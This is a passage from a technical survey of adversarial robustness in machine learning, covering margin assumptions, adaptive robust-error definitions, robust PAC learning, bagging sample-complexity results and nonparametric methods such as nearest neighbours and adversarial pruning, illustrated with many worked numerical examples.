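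The bound can be loose. For the two bell curves with unequal frequencies, the margin rate at ε = 0.5 is 15.5%, but the Bayes classifier's robust error is only 2.2 percentage points above the minimum robust error, and the robust Bayes classifier's standard error is only 2.5 points above the minimum standard error. In the example with stripes as narrow as ε, the margin rate is 1, so the theorem gives no useful limit.

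Chowdhury and Urner write that the margin rate falls to zero as the radius shrinks. This can be false if an input with positive probability lies exactly on the boundary. Suppose the input 0 has label 0 and probability 1/2, and the inputs 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on have label 1 and share the remaining probability. Every ball around 0 contains inputs with label 1, so the margin rate is at least 1/2 at every radius. But for small ε the lowest robust error is tiny, because a classifier can be robustly correct on every input except the label-1 inputs within 2ε of 0, which have little total probability.

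### When the optimal classifiers disagree

Two classifiers can have nearly equal errors and still give different labels to half of the inputs. Chowdhury and Urner show this with random labels. Their inputs are spread evenly over two rectangles, each 1 wide and 2 high, placed side by side 2 apart. Label 1 has probability 1/2 + e/2 in the upper half of each rectangle and 1/2 − e/2 in the lower half.

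The Bayes classifier cuts both rectangles horizontally through the middle. Its standard error is 1/2 − e/2, and an adversary can push any input within ε of the cut across it. These inputs make up a fraction ε of all inputs, so the margin rate is ε, though Chowdhury and Urner give half this value. A classifier that outputs 0 on the left rectangle and 1 on the right has an error of 1/2, but its boundary lies in the empty space between the rectangles, so a small move cannot increase that error.

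With e = 0.1 and ε = 0.095, the Bayes classifier has a standard error of 45% and a robust error of 50.2%, while the left–right classifier has 50% for both. The robust Bayes classifier therefore gives each rectangle a single label and disagrees with the Bayes classifier on half of the inputs. Compared with the Bayes classifier, it lowers robust error by only 0.2 points and raises standard error by 5 points. The theorem's bounds still hold because both differences are below the margin rate of 9.5%.

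Chowdhury and Urner state that this disagreement occurs at every radius the theorem allows, but it occurs only when ε is above e/(1 + e), which is 0.091 here. At ε = 0.05, the Bayes classifier's robust error is 47.75%, and cutting the rectangles through the middle is optimal for both measures.

The other counterexample uses the earlier pair of equally likely inputs at distance D, with deterministic labels and a radius that is slightly too large. The margin rate is 0 up to radius D/2 and 1 beyond it, so the theorem gives no guarantee above D/2, although disagreement is unavoidable only once ε reaches D.

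### Probabilistic Lipschitzness

Chowdhury and Urner relate the margin rate to probabilistic Lipschitzness, an older assumption from the theory of active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labelled. To see the connection, apply an ordinary Lipschitz condition to deterministic labels. If y(x) is the label of x, the condition is

|y(x) − y(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

for all possible inputs x and x′. When the labels differ, the left side is 1, so the inputs must be at least 1/L apart. For two classes with deterministic labels, r-separation is therefore the same as a Lipschitz condition with L = 1/(2r).

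Probabilistic Lipschitzness allows a fraction of the examples to violate the condition, and limits how large this fraction may be for each L. An example violates it if a possible input with the other label lies closer than 1/L. Write ψ(r) for the probability that an example lies within r of a possible input with the other label. Then, apart from ties at exactly these distances,

ψ(r) ≤ Φ(r) ≤ ψ(2r)

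The first inequality holds because f* labels every possible input correctly, so a nearby input from the other class is also a nearby point with a different label. For the second, suppose z is within r of x but f* gives it the other label. Then z is at least as close to the other class as to the class of x, so some input from the other class lies within r of z, and therefore within 2r of x. Measuring distance to the boundary thus gives much the same information as measuring distance to the other class.

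When labels are random, smoothness no longer implies a gap between the classes. *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* allows classes to overlap and assumes a known Lipschitz constant for the label probability. This assumption helps a learner estimate the probability from nearby examples, but the probability can still pass smoothly through 1/2 in the middle of the data, where there are examples on both sides of the boundary and arbitrarily close to it.

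### A radius for each example

All the assumptions so far use one perturbation radius for the whole distribution. If the classes are close together in one region and far apart in another, a large radius makes accuracy and robustness conflict in the first region, while a small radius requires too little robustness in the second.

Chowdhury and Urner give an example with four equally likely points in the plane. On the left, (−1, 0.9) has label 0 and (−1, 1.1) has label 1. On the right, (1, 0.9) has label 0 and (1, 2) has label 1. A horizontal cut at height 1 has zero robust error for any radius below 0.1, but it is only 0.1 from (1, 0.9), even though the nearest point with the other label is 1.1 away. A boundary that is higher on the right could stay farther from (1, 0.9), but its usual robust error at a radius below 0.1 would be no lower.

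One proposal is an "adaptive" robust error, which compares a classifier h with the Bayes classifier f*. Around each example, take the largest ball on which f* gives a single label. The classifier h fails on the example if it mislabels the example or gives a different label to another point in the ball. In the four-point example, the ball has radius 0.1 around each point on the left and 0.55 around each point on the right. Since f* never changes its label within a ball, its adaptive robust error equals its standard error. This holds for every distribution, including those with overlapping classes, so the trade-off between accuracy and robustness disappears by definition.

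This error depends on the unknown f*, so nobody can compute it on real data. As a substitute, Chowdhury and Urner put a ball around each training example, with a radius equal to a constant c times the distance to the nearest example with a different label. They add random points from each ball to the training data, with the label of the example at its centre. If c is at most 1/2, balls around examples with different labels do not overlap, since each radius is at most half the distance between the two centres.

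*Max Margin Adversarial Training* applies a similar idea to neural networks. For each example, the method searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's label and trains the network to increase that perturbation's size. The radius depends on both the current network and the data, rather than being fixed at ε.

In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) replace balls with larger regions. For an example x whose more likely label is 1, the region contains every point that is closer to x than to any input where label 0 is at least as likely. They define the region in the same way when label 0 is more likely, with the labels swapped. If both labels are equally likely at x, the region contains only x.

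Such a region can extend without limit away from the other class. For (1, 0.9) in the four-point example, it includes all the points directly below. The nearest-class extension of the Bayes classifier gives a single label throughout each region, so its robust accuracy with these regions equals the highest possible standard accuracy. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also prove that no equally accurate classifier can be robust on strictly larger regions around every example. Some classifiers are robust on larger regions in one part of the space, but only on smaller regions in another.

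When classes overlap, the required regions become very small near the boundary. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the probability of label 1 at x is x itself. The Bayes classifier predicts label 1 above 1/2 and has an error of 25% on unperturbed inputs. The region for the input 0.6 extends down only to 0.55, and the region for 0.502 extends down to 0.501. The robust error with these regions is also 25%. Against an adversary who can move every input by 0.05, the robust error is 30.25%, and no classifier has a lower one at that radius.

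### Perturbation sets shaped by the data

A norm ball also treats all directions alike. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an image of rose hips. Noise or motion blur can change some pixel values by 240/255, almost their full range, and leave the rose hips recognisable. Another change of the same ℓ∞ size turns the picture into an image of a different class, so no ℓ∞ radius allows the noise or blur and excludes this change.

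Their alternative, called projected displacement, measures how far a move goes towards other classes. A direction u is "unsafe" at x if moving far enough along it changes the true label. Let g(x, u) be the distance one can move in that direction before leaving the class. The size of a move δ is then

the largest value of max(δ · u, 0) / g(x, u) over all unsafe directions u

where δ · u is the length of the part of δ that points along u. A move directly away from every other class has size zero, however long it is. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that the true labelling is robust to all moves of size at most 1, so perfect accuracy and perfect robustness are compatible under this measure.

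Nobody knows the true class regions of photographs, so Muthukumar and colleagues select 50 representative training images from each class. They treat the directions from x to the selected images in other classes as unsafe, and set g for each direction to half the distance from x to that image. A move then has size at most 1 exactly when it ends at a point at least as close to x as to every selected image from another class. Apart from ties, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri use the same region, but define it with the full distribution instead of a small set of images.

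They tested the measure on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 30 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Many harmless corruptions were as large in ℓ∞ as the differences between images of different classes. With projected displacement, one threshold admitted most of the corruptions and excluded the changes from one class to another. This is partly by definition, because moving all the way to one of the selected images always has a size of at least 2. Severe fog, frost and snow also scored high, as expected, since they hide much of the picture.

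Muthukumar and colleagues then re-evaluated published robust networks, limiting an adversary to 16/255 in both ℓ∞ and projected displacement. The best network's robust accuracy rose from 25% under the ℓ∞ limit alone to 32% under both limits, and another's rose from 4% to 17%. Some rise was expected, because an extra limit can only weaken the adversary. The limit of 16/255 is also far below 1, the size up to which they treat moves as safe. Many of the excluded moves may therefore leave the true label unchanged, so the rise does not show how many of the original failures came from real changes of class.

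### Abstention and the size of the gap

As in the earlier two-point example, a classifier that may reject moved inputs needs a gap between classes of more than ε, rather than more than 2ε. To benefit from this option, it must recognise genuine inputs it has never seen, because rejecting an unmodified input counts as an error.

Merkli et al. (2022), in *Just Avoid Robust Inaccuracy*, use a less demanding rule. They train a network to be robust only on inputs that it labels correctly, and have it abstain where its label is not robust, which lets them combine it with other models. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, the method raised an existing model's robust accuracy from 26.2% to 87.8% and its standard accuracy from 97.8% to 98.0%.

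These are large gains at one eighth of the usual benchmark radius, where conflicts between examples are less likely. For a combined system to be robust, the choice of which model answers must also be robust. Otherwise, an adversary could push an input from a region where a robust model answers to one where a fragile model does.

### Whether the adversary has to respect the data

The obvious objection to adaptive requirements is that a threat model should describe what an attacker can do, and an attacker does not become weaker when two classes are close together. In the four-point example, the nearest-class classifier has an adaptive robust error of zero, but an attacker who can move inputs by 0.15 still succeeds on both points on the left, which are half of the data.

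The choice of requirement also affects which classifier we would pick. Against this attacker, a classifier could give both points on the left the same label, which would protect one of them and give a robust error of 1/4. That labeling would count as a mistake under the adaptive error, so the classifier that fails on both points would be better by that measure.

Defenders of adaptive requirements reply that a classifier should change its label when the true label changes. Chowdhury and Urner (2022), in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that the process generating the data determines whether a change of label is justified. Muthukumar and colleagues define an adversarial perturbation as one that leaves the true label unchanged. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* similarly criticizes the usual robust error for rewarding constant output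 even where the output should change. It proposes local equivariance instead, which lets a model's output change with the input.

This reply is convincing when the moved input has a true label of its own. But the data may not determine a true label for points between two classes, and the nearest-class rule labels them only by convention. Muthukumar and colleagues exclude moves that leave the domain of valid inputs because, they argue, a classifier need not label points outside it. An attacker may still submit such a point, and a deployed classifier will have to respond to it.

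The reply also assumes that the label describes the input as it now appears. That is reasonable for the content of a photograph. But a malicious program rewritten until its measured features match those of a harmless one is still malicious, because its label depends on what it does. In such cases the attacker's abilities determine the right radius, and if that radius exceeds half the gap between the classes, accuracy and robustness do conflict.

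## Guarantees that hold for every distribution

Separation and a low margin rate are assumptions about the distribution, and a learner cannot confirm either from a sample alone. Learning theory offers strong guarantees for ordinary accuracy even when the learner knows nothing about the distribution. What we can guarantee for robustness depends on how we define a robust error and what we compare the learner with.

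### PAC learning

In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the learner has a class H of candidate classifiers, such as all straight lines in the plane. It knows only that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution. The learner PAC-learns H if, for every tolerance τ and failure probability δ, there is a sample size such that, for every distribution, the learner's standard error is at most τ above the lowest in H with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample size depends on the VC dimension v of H, which is the size of the largest set of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers that cut a line at some point and label everything above the cut 1 and everything below it 0 have v = 1, because no cut labels the lower of two points 1 and the higher one 0. Straight lines in the plane have v = 3. A learner can PAC-learn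 H exactly when v is finite. If some classifier in H has zero error, the best learners need on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/τ examples.

The simplest robust version of this guarantee would be low robust error on every distribution. No classifier can achieve this if we judge it by the original example's label, because some distributions contain nearby examples with different labels. One response is to change the definition of robust error.

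### Two definitions of robust error

Suppose a true labelling c gives every point its correct label, including points that never occur as examples. Gourdeau and colleagues call the usual robust error of a classifier h "constant in the ball". They call the alternative mentioned earlier, which uses the moved point's own label, "exact in the ball":

Constant in the ball: Pr[ h(z) ≠ c(X) for some z in B(X, ε) ]

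Exact in the ball: Pr[ h(z) ≠ c(z) for some z in B(X, ε) ]

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) calls the second "error region" risk, because the adversary succeeds by reaching a point where h and c differ.

The two definitions can rank classifiers in opposite orders. In the earlier two-point example, the input 0 has label 0 and probability 0.9, and the input 0.3 has label 1 and probability 0.1. Suppose ε = 0.2 and the true label changes at 0.15.

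| Classifier | Constant-in-the-ball error | Exact-in-the-ball error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label 1 from 0.15 upward (the true labelling) | 1 | 0 |
| Label 1 from 0.25 upward | 0.1 | 1 |
| Always label 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

Conflicting pairs do not force any error under the second definition. The cut at 0.25 does well under the first definition, but it mislabels the points between 0.15 and 0.25, and an adversary can move either input to some of those points.

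If the true label never changes within ε of a possible example, c(z) equals c(X) and the definitions agree. They diverge as the ball grows, and once it covers the whole space, a constant classifier is best under the first definition and the true labelling is best under the second (Gourdeau, 2023, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*). The second definition also requires a true labelling to exist, so it does not cover random labels such as those of the blurred photograph.

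Low standard error gives little protection under the second definition when inputs have many features. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* studies strings of d random bits whose true label is 1 when certain bits are all 1. An adversary who can flip on the order of √d bits can raise a classifier's error from 1% to 50%, because about half of all strings lie within that many flips of a string the classifier gets wrong.

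### When the data do not determine nearby labels

The true labelling is a perfect classifier under the exact-in-the-ball definition, but a learner has to find it from examples. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can be impossible, using a distribution with all its probability on one input.

Suppose inputs are strings of three bits, the adversary may flip one bit, and only the string 000 ever occurs. There are two candidates for the true labelling:

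- **Rule A** outputs 1 if the first bit is 1.
- **Rule B** outputs 1 if the first two bits are both 1.

Both rules label 000 as 0, so under either rule the sample contains only copies of 000 with label 0. But the adversary can change 000 to 100, which has label 1 under rule A and label 0 under rule B. The learner's classifier gives 100 a single label, which is wrong under one of the rules, so its robust errors under the two rules add up to at least 1. If a coin flip decides which rule is true, the learner's expected robust error is at least 1/2, however many examples it sees. Its standard error can still be zero, since it only has to label 000 correctly.

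Gourdeau and colleagues proved in 2019 that something similar happens for almost every class of rules on bit strings, even if the adversary may flip only one bit. The exceptions are "trivial" classes, which contain either one rule or two rules that disagree on every string, so a learner needs at most one example to identify the true rule. Any other class contains two rules that agree on some string and disagree on another. If we flip bits one at a time to get from the first string to the second, some flip must turn agreement into disagreement. The string just before that flip has the same role as 000.

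The general theorem uses a distribution on which every string can occur, so a large enough sample would reveal the true rule, but the number of examples needed grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the string. Suppose the two rules depend on ten bits, each of which differs from its usual value with probability one in a million. A sample of 10,000 examples then has about a 90% chance of containing only the usual values, on which the rules agree. Yet on almost every test example, the adversary can exploit the rules' disagreement, so the learner's expected robust error is at least 0.45.

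This failure comes from missing information. In the three-bit example, every training example has the same label, so there is no conflicting pair. Anyone who knew whether rule A or rule B was true could write down a classifier with zero robust error. Under the first definition, a conflicting pair makes zero robust error impossible even for someone who knows the whole distribution. The three-bit distribution is easy under that definition, because "always 0" has zero robust error whichever rule is true.

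Less contrived distributions can cause the same problem. Suppose all strings are equally likely, and each of two rules outputs 1 only if its own 40 bits are all 1, where the rules share no bits. The chance that either rule outputs 1 in a million examples is about two in a million, so the sample almost never distinguishes them. But at least half of all strings have 20 or more ones among the second rule's 40 bits. An adversary who can flip up to 20 bits can set the rest to 1, which makes the second rule output 1 while the first almost always still outputs 0. If the two rules are equally likely to be the true one, every learner has an expected robust error of at least about 1/4.

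For rules of this kind, Gourdeau and colleagues found that the most flips a learner can cope with from a polynomial number of examples is of order log d for strings of d bits. Learners can also cope with this many flips on non-uniform distributions where neighbouring strings have similar probabilities. The learner can identify short rules exactly because they output 1 often enough. Long rules output 0 on nearly every string the adversary can reach, so small mistakes about them rarely matter.

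### Queries near the data

If a learner could check its robust errors on the training examples, a finite class would be easy to learn under either definition. A classifier with robust error above τ gets through n examples without a robust mistake with probability at most (1 − τ)ⁿ. For a class of N classifiers,

n = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / τ

examples are enough to expose every such classifier with probability at least 1 − δ. For a thousand classifiers and τ = δ = 0.01, this is about 1,150 examples. Under the first definition, the learner has all the information for this check, because it knows each example's label and ball. Under the second, it also needs the true labels of the moved points.

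In the 2022 paper by Gourdeau and colleagues, the learner can request this information through local equivalence queries. For each query, the learner submits a classifier and finds out whether it matches the true labelling throughout a ball around a training example. If it doesn't, the learner receives a point in the ball where the two differ.

The query ball has to be as large as the adversary's. Suppose the adversary may flip k bits and only the all-zero string occurs. Suppose also that the true rule is either the one that outputs 1 exactly when the first k bits are all 1 or the one that does so exactly when the first k + 1 bits are all 1. Both rules output 0 everywhere within k − 1 flips of the all-zero string, so a learner cannot tell them apart even with unlimited queries at that radius, but it can with one query at radius k.

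With queries at the full radius, learning can be efficient. One example is learning conjunctions, which output 1 if every bit in some chosen set has a required value. The learner starts with a rule that requires every bit to be both 0 and 1, and therefore always outputs 0. Whenever it receives a string whose true label is 1, it drops the requirements that the string violates. Its rule never outputs 1 where the true label is 0, so every counterexample has true label 1 and removes at least one requirement. The rule starts with 2d requirements, so the learner receives at most 2d counterexamples. A training example that has passed still passes after later changes, so the learner makes at most n + 2d queries. For 100 bits and τ = δ = 0.01, the formula above gives n of about 11,450, so the learner makes at most about 11,650 queries.

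Asking for the true labels of individual points near the data is less powerful. Querying the label of 100 solves the three-bit example. But Gourdeau and colleagues show that when all strings are equally likely, 2^k examples and 2^(k−1) label queries can be too few to learn conjunctions against k flips. For k = 30, that is about a billion examples and half a billion queries. Conjunctions with many requirements almost always output 0, and each 0 rules out only a few of the possible rules.

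For cuts on a line, even a learner with equivalence queries may never finish, because the counterexamples can keep getting closer to the true cut. Gourdeau and colleagues avoid this by limiting the adversary's precision. A counterexample counts only if the learner's classifier and the true one disagree throughout a small interval around it. If the cut lies between 0 and 1 and the interval extends 0.001 to each side, the best strategy makes at most eight mistakes.

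All these results assume that someone can answer the queries. The 2022 paper mentions an early experiment with handwritten characters in which the learner's queries often looked meaningless to the people labelling them. Queries close to real examples are less likely to have this problem, but points between two classes may still have no clear label.

### Two ways to keep the original definition

Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, the learner can detect its robust errors on the sample, and only conflicts in the data prevent a guarantee. There are two standard ways to deal with these conflicts.

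One option is to assume that the distribution is robustly realizable, meaning that some classifier in H has zero robust error. The learner must then bring its robust error below τ. Standard error never exceeds robust error, so a learner that succeeds is also accurate.

Robust realizability is a separation assumption that depends on the class of classifiers, H. If points with different labels are more than 2ε apart, some function has zero robust error, but H may not contain it. In the earlier example with two points in class A and one almost midway between them in class B, the nearest-class rule has zero robust error at ε = 0.2, but no straight line does.

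The other approach assumes nothing about the distribution and promises less. In this "agnostic" setting, the learner only has to come close to the lowest robust error in H:

R_ε(A(S)) ≤ the lowest R_ε(h) for any h in H, plus τ

This guarantee still holds when there is a conflicting pair, because the pair also raises the error of every classifier in H. In the two-point example at ε = 0.2, the best cut has a robust error of 0.1, so the learner may have an error of up to 0.1 + τ. If two equally likely inputs with different labels are ε apart, the guarantee only limits the error to 1/2 + τ, which is no better than guessing.

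The agnostic guarantee also does little to ensure standard accuracy. In the two-point example, a learner that returns the constant classifier still satisfies the guarantee, even though the cut at 0.25 is equally robust and more accurate.

### Why a robust learner may have to leave its class

Ordinary PAC learning works by choosing the classifier in H with the fewest mistakes on the sample. Its robust counterpart, robust empirical risk minimization, chooses the one with the fewest robust mistakes. Adversarial training approximates this in practice by training a network on perturbed examples.

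Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) prove in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this method and every other "proper" learner, meaning one that always returns a classifier from H, can fail even when v = 1 and some classifier in H has zero robust error.

For a sample of 100, the construction uses 300 inputs, all with label 1, whose balls do not overlap. Each classifier in H outputs 0 at one point in each of 100 balls and 1 everywhere else. H contains such a classifier for every choice of 100 balls, and no two classifiers output 0 at the same point. The VC dimension of H is therefore 1, because labelling two points in every possible way would require two classifiers to output 0 at the same point.

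Now choose 200 of the 300 inputs at random, and let only these occur, with equal probability. Some classifier in H has all its exceptions in the other 100 balls, so its robust error is zero. A learner with 100 examples can avoid exceptions in the balls it has seen, but its classifier must then have 100 exceptions among the rest. At least half of the unseen balls belong to inputs that occur, so on average at least 50 exceptions fall in them. The expected robust error is therefore at least 50/200, or 1/4.

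A larger sample would solve this particular problem, but the same construction works for any sample size if it has enough inputs. Montasser and colleagues combine the constructions for all sample sizes into one class with v = 1, which no proper learner can robustly learn.

A learner that may return a function outside H can easily succeed here by returning the majority vote of any three different classifiers from H. At most one of the three outputs 0 at any given point, so the majority always outputs 1 and has zero robust error, which no single classifier in H achieves everywhere.

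Montasser and colleagues also prove that, for every class with finite VC dimension and every choice of perturbation sets, some learner that uses voting succeeds in both the robustly realizable and the agnostic settings. The learner runs robust empirical risk minimization on many small subsets of the sample and combines the resulting classifiers by boosting, which concentrates each round on the perturbed points that earlier classifiers got wrong. In the realizable case, it needs on the order of v × v*/τ examples, ignoring logarithms. Here v* is the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of points and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers for which every possible combination of outputs occurs at some point. For straight boundaries v* is of the same order as v, but for some classes it is as large as 2^(v+1) − 1. If v = 10, the bound could be about 2,000 times larger than for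 ordinary learning.

### Bagging removes the extra examples

In 2026, two independent papers removed this factor. Both use versions of bagging, an older method that trains many classifiers on random parts of the data and lets them vote. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, draws random samples with replacement from the training data, runs robust empirical risk minimization on each, and takes the majority vote. If the distribution is robustly realizable, the robust error after n examples is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

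(v + log(1/δ)) / n

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, obtain the same rate by keeping each training example with probability 1/2. They also prove the best possible rate in the agnostic setting, where on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/τ² examples are enough. In that setting, the learner uses held-out data to choose the share of votes required to predict label 1. Both rates match those for ordinary PAC learning up to constant factors, so requiring robustness adds at most a constant factor to the number of examples needed for a guarantee that holds for every distribution.

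Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof for the realizable case counts subsets of the sample. An example is hard if, when the learner trains on all the other examples, the vote is wrong at some perturbed version of it. The proof fixes one such point for each hard example. At least half of the subsets that omit the example produce classifiers that are wrong at that point, while every subset that includes the example produces a classifier that is right there.

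Suppose there are q hard examples. Averaging shows that at least one subset in 16 produces a classifier that is wrong at q/5 or more of the fixed points. A class with VC dimension v can produce at most roughly (eq/v)^v different patterns of mistakes on q points, where e is about 2.718, so one of these patterns must come from a large share of the subsets. All the subsets that produce this pattern must omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets do so. This fraction is too small when q is large, so q can be at most 60v.

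A new test example is like a training example that the learner left out, so the expected robust error is at most about 60v/n. For v = 10 and a million training examples, the bound is about 0.06%. The argument works for balls of any shape or size because it uses only one perturbed point for each hard example.

The equal rates describe the worst distribution for each kind of learning. On a particular distribution, robust learning can still need many more examples than ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues mention an earlier result on two bell-curve classes with d features, where ordinary learning needs a number of examples that doesn't grow with d, but robust learning needs at least on the order of √d / log d.

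Bagging also needs many classifiers. Montasser shows that on the order of v* + log(1/δ) classifiers are enough, and that the number must sometimes depend on v*. For v = 10, some classes require at least 2,047 runs of robust empirical risk minimization. With fewer runs, a learner that relies on them has a robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3 on some distribution, even with unlimited data. Ordinary learning, by contrast, can achieve its best rate by combining three classifiers. Each robust run is also a hard optimization problem, which adversarial training solves only approximately. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting among adversarially trained networks would improve robustness on new data.

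### Classes with infinite VC dimension

A finite VC dimension is sufficient but not necessary for robust learning. If the adversary can replace any input with any other, only the two constant classifiers can be robustly correct on even one example. In the realizable case, the learner then needs only one example to determine which constant to use, even if H contains every possible function.

*Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) defines another dimension, which depends on both the class and the perturbation sets, and proves that robust learning is possible exactly when this dimension is finite. It also shows that some learners fail because they examine perturbations only around the training examples, as adversarial training does. In the paper's example, inputs come in pairs, one labeled 1 and the other 0, and each pair has a third point that the adversary can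 reach from exactly one of the two inputs. Every classifier in H labels the pairs correctly, but H allows any labels on the third points. A learner that knows all the perturbation sets can label every third point without any data, but one that knows only the sets around its training examples has to guess for every pair it has not seen, and its expected robust error can stay at 1/6 or more for any sample size.

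## What learning costs when the classes are separated

If the classes are more than 2ε apart, some classifier has zero robust error, but a learner still has to find one from a finite sample. With enough data, some very simple learners succeed.

### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour learner copies the label of the closest training example. Suppose the classes are more than 2ε + Δ apart, and some training example lies within Δ of the input x. If an adversary moves x by up to ε, that example is at most ε + Δ from the moved point. The nearest training example is at least as close, so it lies within 2ε + Δ of x and must have the same label as x. The learner can therefore fail only on inputs with no training example within Δ. Write m(x) for the probability that a random example lies within Δ of x. After n examples,

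expected robust error ≤ the average of (1 − m(X))ⁿ

and this tends to zero as n grows. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, proved a bound of this kind for inputs deep enough inside a region where the label is certain.

In the earlier example with classes on the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 1.5 to 2, let all inputs be equally likely, ε = 0.2 and Δ just under 0.1. A hundred examples then bring the bound below 0.01%. The bound is much weaker in many dimensions. If the inputs fill a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, m(x) is about 10⁻⁷ for the same Δ, measured in ℓ∞, so the learner needs tens of millions of examples.

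Nearest-neighbour classifiers are not robust when labels are random. Wang and colleagues proved that if both labels are possible at x and their probabilities vary continuously, the distance from x to the nearest point with a different predicted label shrinks to zero as the sample grows. This happens because a dense sample contains both labels arbitrarily close to x. Voting among the five nearest examples doesn't help. If label 0 has probability 0.3, five neighbours all have label 0 only 0.24% of the time, but an adversary can choose among thousands of groups of five near x in a dense sample.

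### Accurate methods that stay fragile

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri studied a wider family of methods, which label a point by a weighted vote of the training examples. Such a method achieves ordinary accuracy on separated data if distant training examples lose their influence on the label of a typical input as the sample grows. They prove that it also achieves robustness if distant examples lose their influence at every point an adversary can reach from that input. Nearest neighbours meets this condition, and so does voting with weights that fall off quickly with distance, such as Gaussian weights.

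A histogram classifier can fail to be robust even when the classes are separated. This method divides the space into cells, splits any cell that holds too many examples, and labels each cell by majority vote. Suppose the classes are equally common, with label 1 spread evenly from 0 to 0.25 and label 0 from 0.5 to 1. With enough data, one cell runs from 0.25 to 0.5. It contains no examples, so it gets the default label, here 0. At ε = 0.1, an adversary can push any input above 0.15 into this cell, so 40% of class 1 can be misclassified. More data brings standard accuracy close to 100%, but robust accuracy stays at 80%. A threshold at 0.375 would achieve 100% on both.

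Weights that fall off too slowly cause a similar failure. Suppose 10% of examples are at −1 with label 0 and 90% are at 1 with label 1, and each training example gets a vote of 1/(1 + t), where t is its distance divided by a bandwidth that shrinks as the sample grows. Both inputs eventually get the right label. At −0.7, however, the examples at −1 are only 5.7 times closer than those at 1, and there are nine times fewer of them, so they lose the vote. An adversary with ε = 0.3 can fool the classifier on every example at −1, although the classes are 2 apart. (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri use a weight that levels off above zero, but with that weight the classifier also mislabels the unmodified inputs at −1.)

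They also tested nearest neighbours and histograms on a standard artificial dataset of two interleaved crescents. As the sample grew, robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 approached 100% for nearest neighbours but settled at about 50% for histograms.

### Adversarial pruning

If the classes are not separated, a learner can make the training set separated by deleting examples. Yang, Rashtchian, Wang and Chaudhuri proposed this method, called adversarial pruning, in 2019. It deletes as few examples as possible so that any two remaining examples with different labels are more than 2ε apart. For two classes, the deleted examples are the ones that the matching method drops from the conflict graph. An ordinary learner then trains on the remaining examples.

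Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that nearest neighbours trained on the pruned data approach the lowest possible robust error on every distribution, including those with random labels. The guarantee applies at any radius slightly smaller than the one used for pruning. The same guarantee holds for Gaussian weights.

Pruning is designed only to reduce robust error, so it can lower standard accuracy more than necessary. In the earlier six-point example, it can delete the inputs 0 and 3. Nearest neighbours then mislabels both, although an equally robust classifier mislabels only the input 3.

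These guarantees describe what happens as the sample grows without limit, and they give no rate that holds for every distribution.

### Learning a straight boundary

In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021) calculated how many examples a learner needs to be robust in a simple case. They assume that some straight boundary has zero robust error, which is stronger than assuming a gap between the classes.

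A max-margin learner chooses the straight boundary farthest from the closest training examples. Its expected standard error after n examples is at most of order ρ²/n, whatever the number of features d. Here ρ is the diameter of the data divided by the largest distance a straight boundary can keep from every possible input, both measured in ℓ2. For robust error, every learning algorithm has a lower bound that grows with d. For any algorithm and any n, some distribution with ρ below a fixed limit (which must be above 20) makes the expected robust error at least of order d/n. If the number of features grows tenfold, a robust learner may need ten times as many examples, while the guarantee for standard accuracy doesn't change.

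In the hard distributions, the ε-balls around the two classes touch, so only one straight boundary is robust. A robust learner needs enough examples from the edges of the classes to find that boundary's direction in d dimensions. A learner that only has to be accurate doesn't need these examples, because its boundary can pass anywhere through the gap between the classes.

This is compatible with the equal worst-case rates that Hanneke and Shaeiri proved, because ordinary learning of straight boundaries also has an error of order d/n on its worst distribution. A wide gap makes ordinary learning much easier than this worst case, but it may not help a robust learner if the adversary can move points by half the gap's width.

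Robust learning can stop needing extra training data if a straight boundary separates the classes with some room beyond ε. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a version of the perceptron, an algorithm that corrects a straight boundary one mistake at a time. For each training example, their algorithm finds the point in the ε-ball where the current boundary does worst. If the boundary mislabels that point, the algorithm multiplies the point by its label of +1 or −1 and adds the result to the weights. The expected robust error is at most of order ρ_ε²/n, where ρ_ε is defined like ρ but for the data together with their ε-balls. This bound does not include the number of features, d, directly, but the diameter can depend on d. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε has an ℓ2 diameter of 2ε√d, so under ℓ∞ attacks ρ_ε² grows in proportion to d unless the room beyond ε grows too.

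The recent paper *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* studies simplified transformers that learn a new task from labelled examples in their input. It proves that, for overlapping bell curves, robust prediction also needs more of these examples than ordinary prediction to come equally close to the best possible error.

### Small errors on two spheres

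A classifier that is almost never wrong can still misclassify a point near almost every input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. One class lies on the sphere of radius 1 and the other on the sphere of radius 1.3, so the classes are 0.3 apart.

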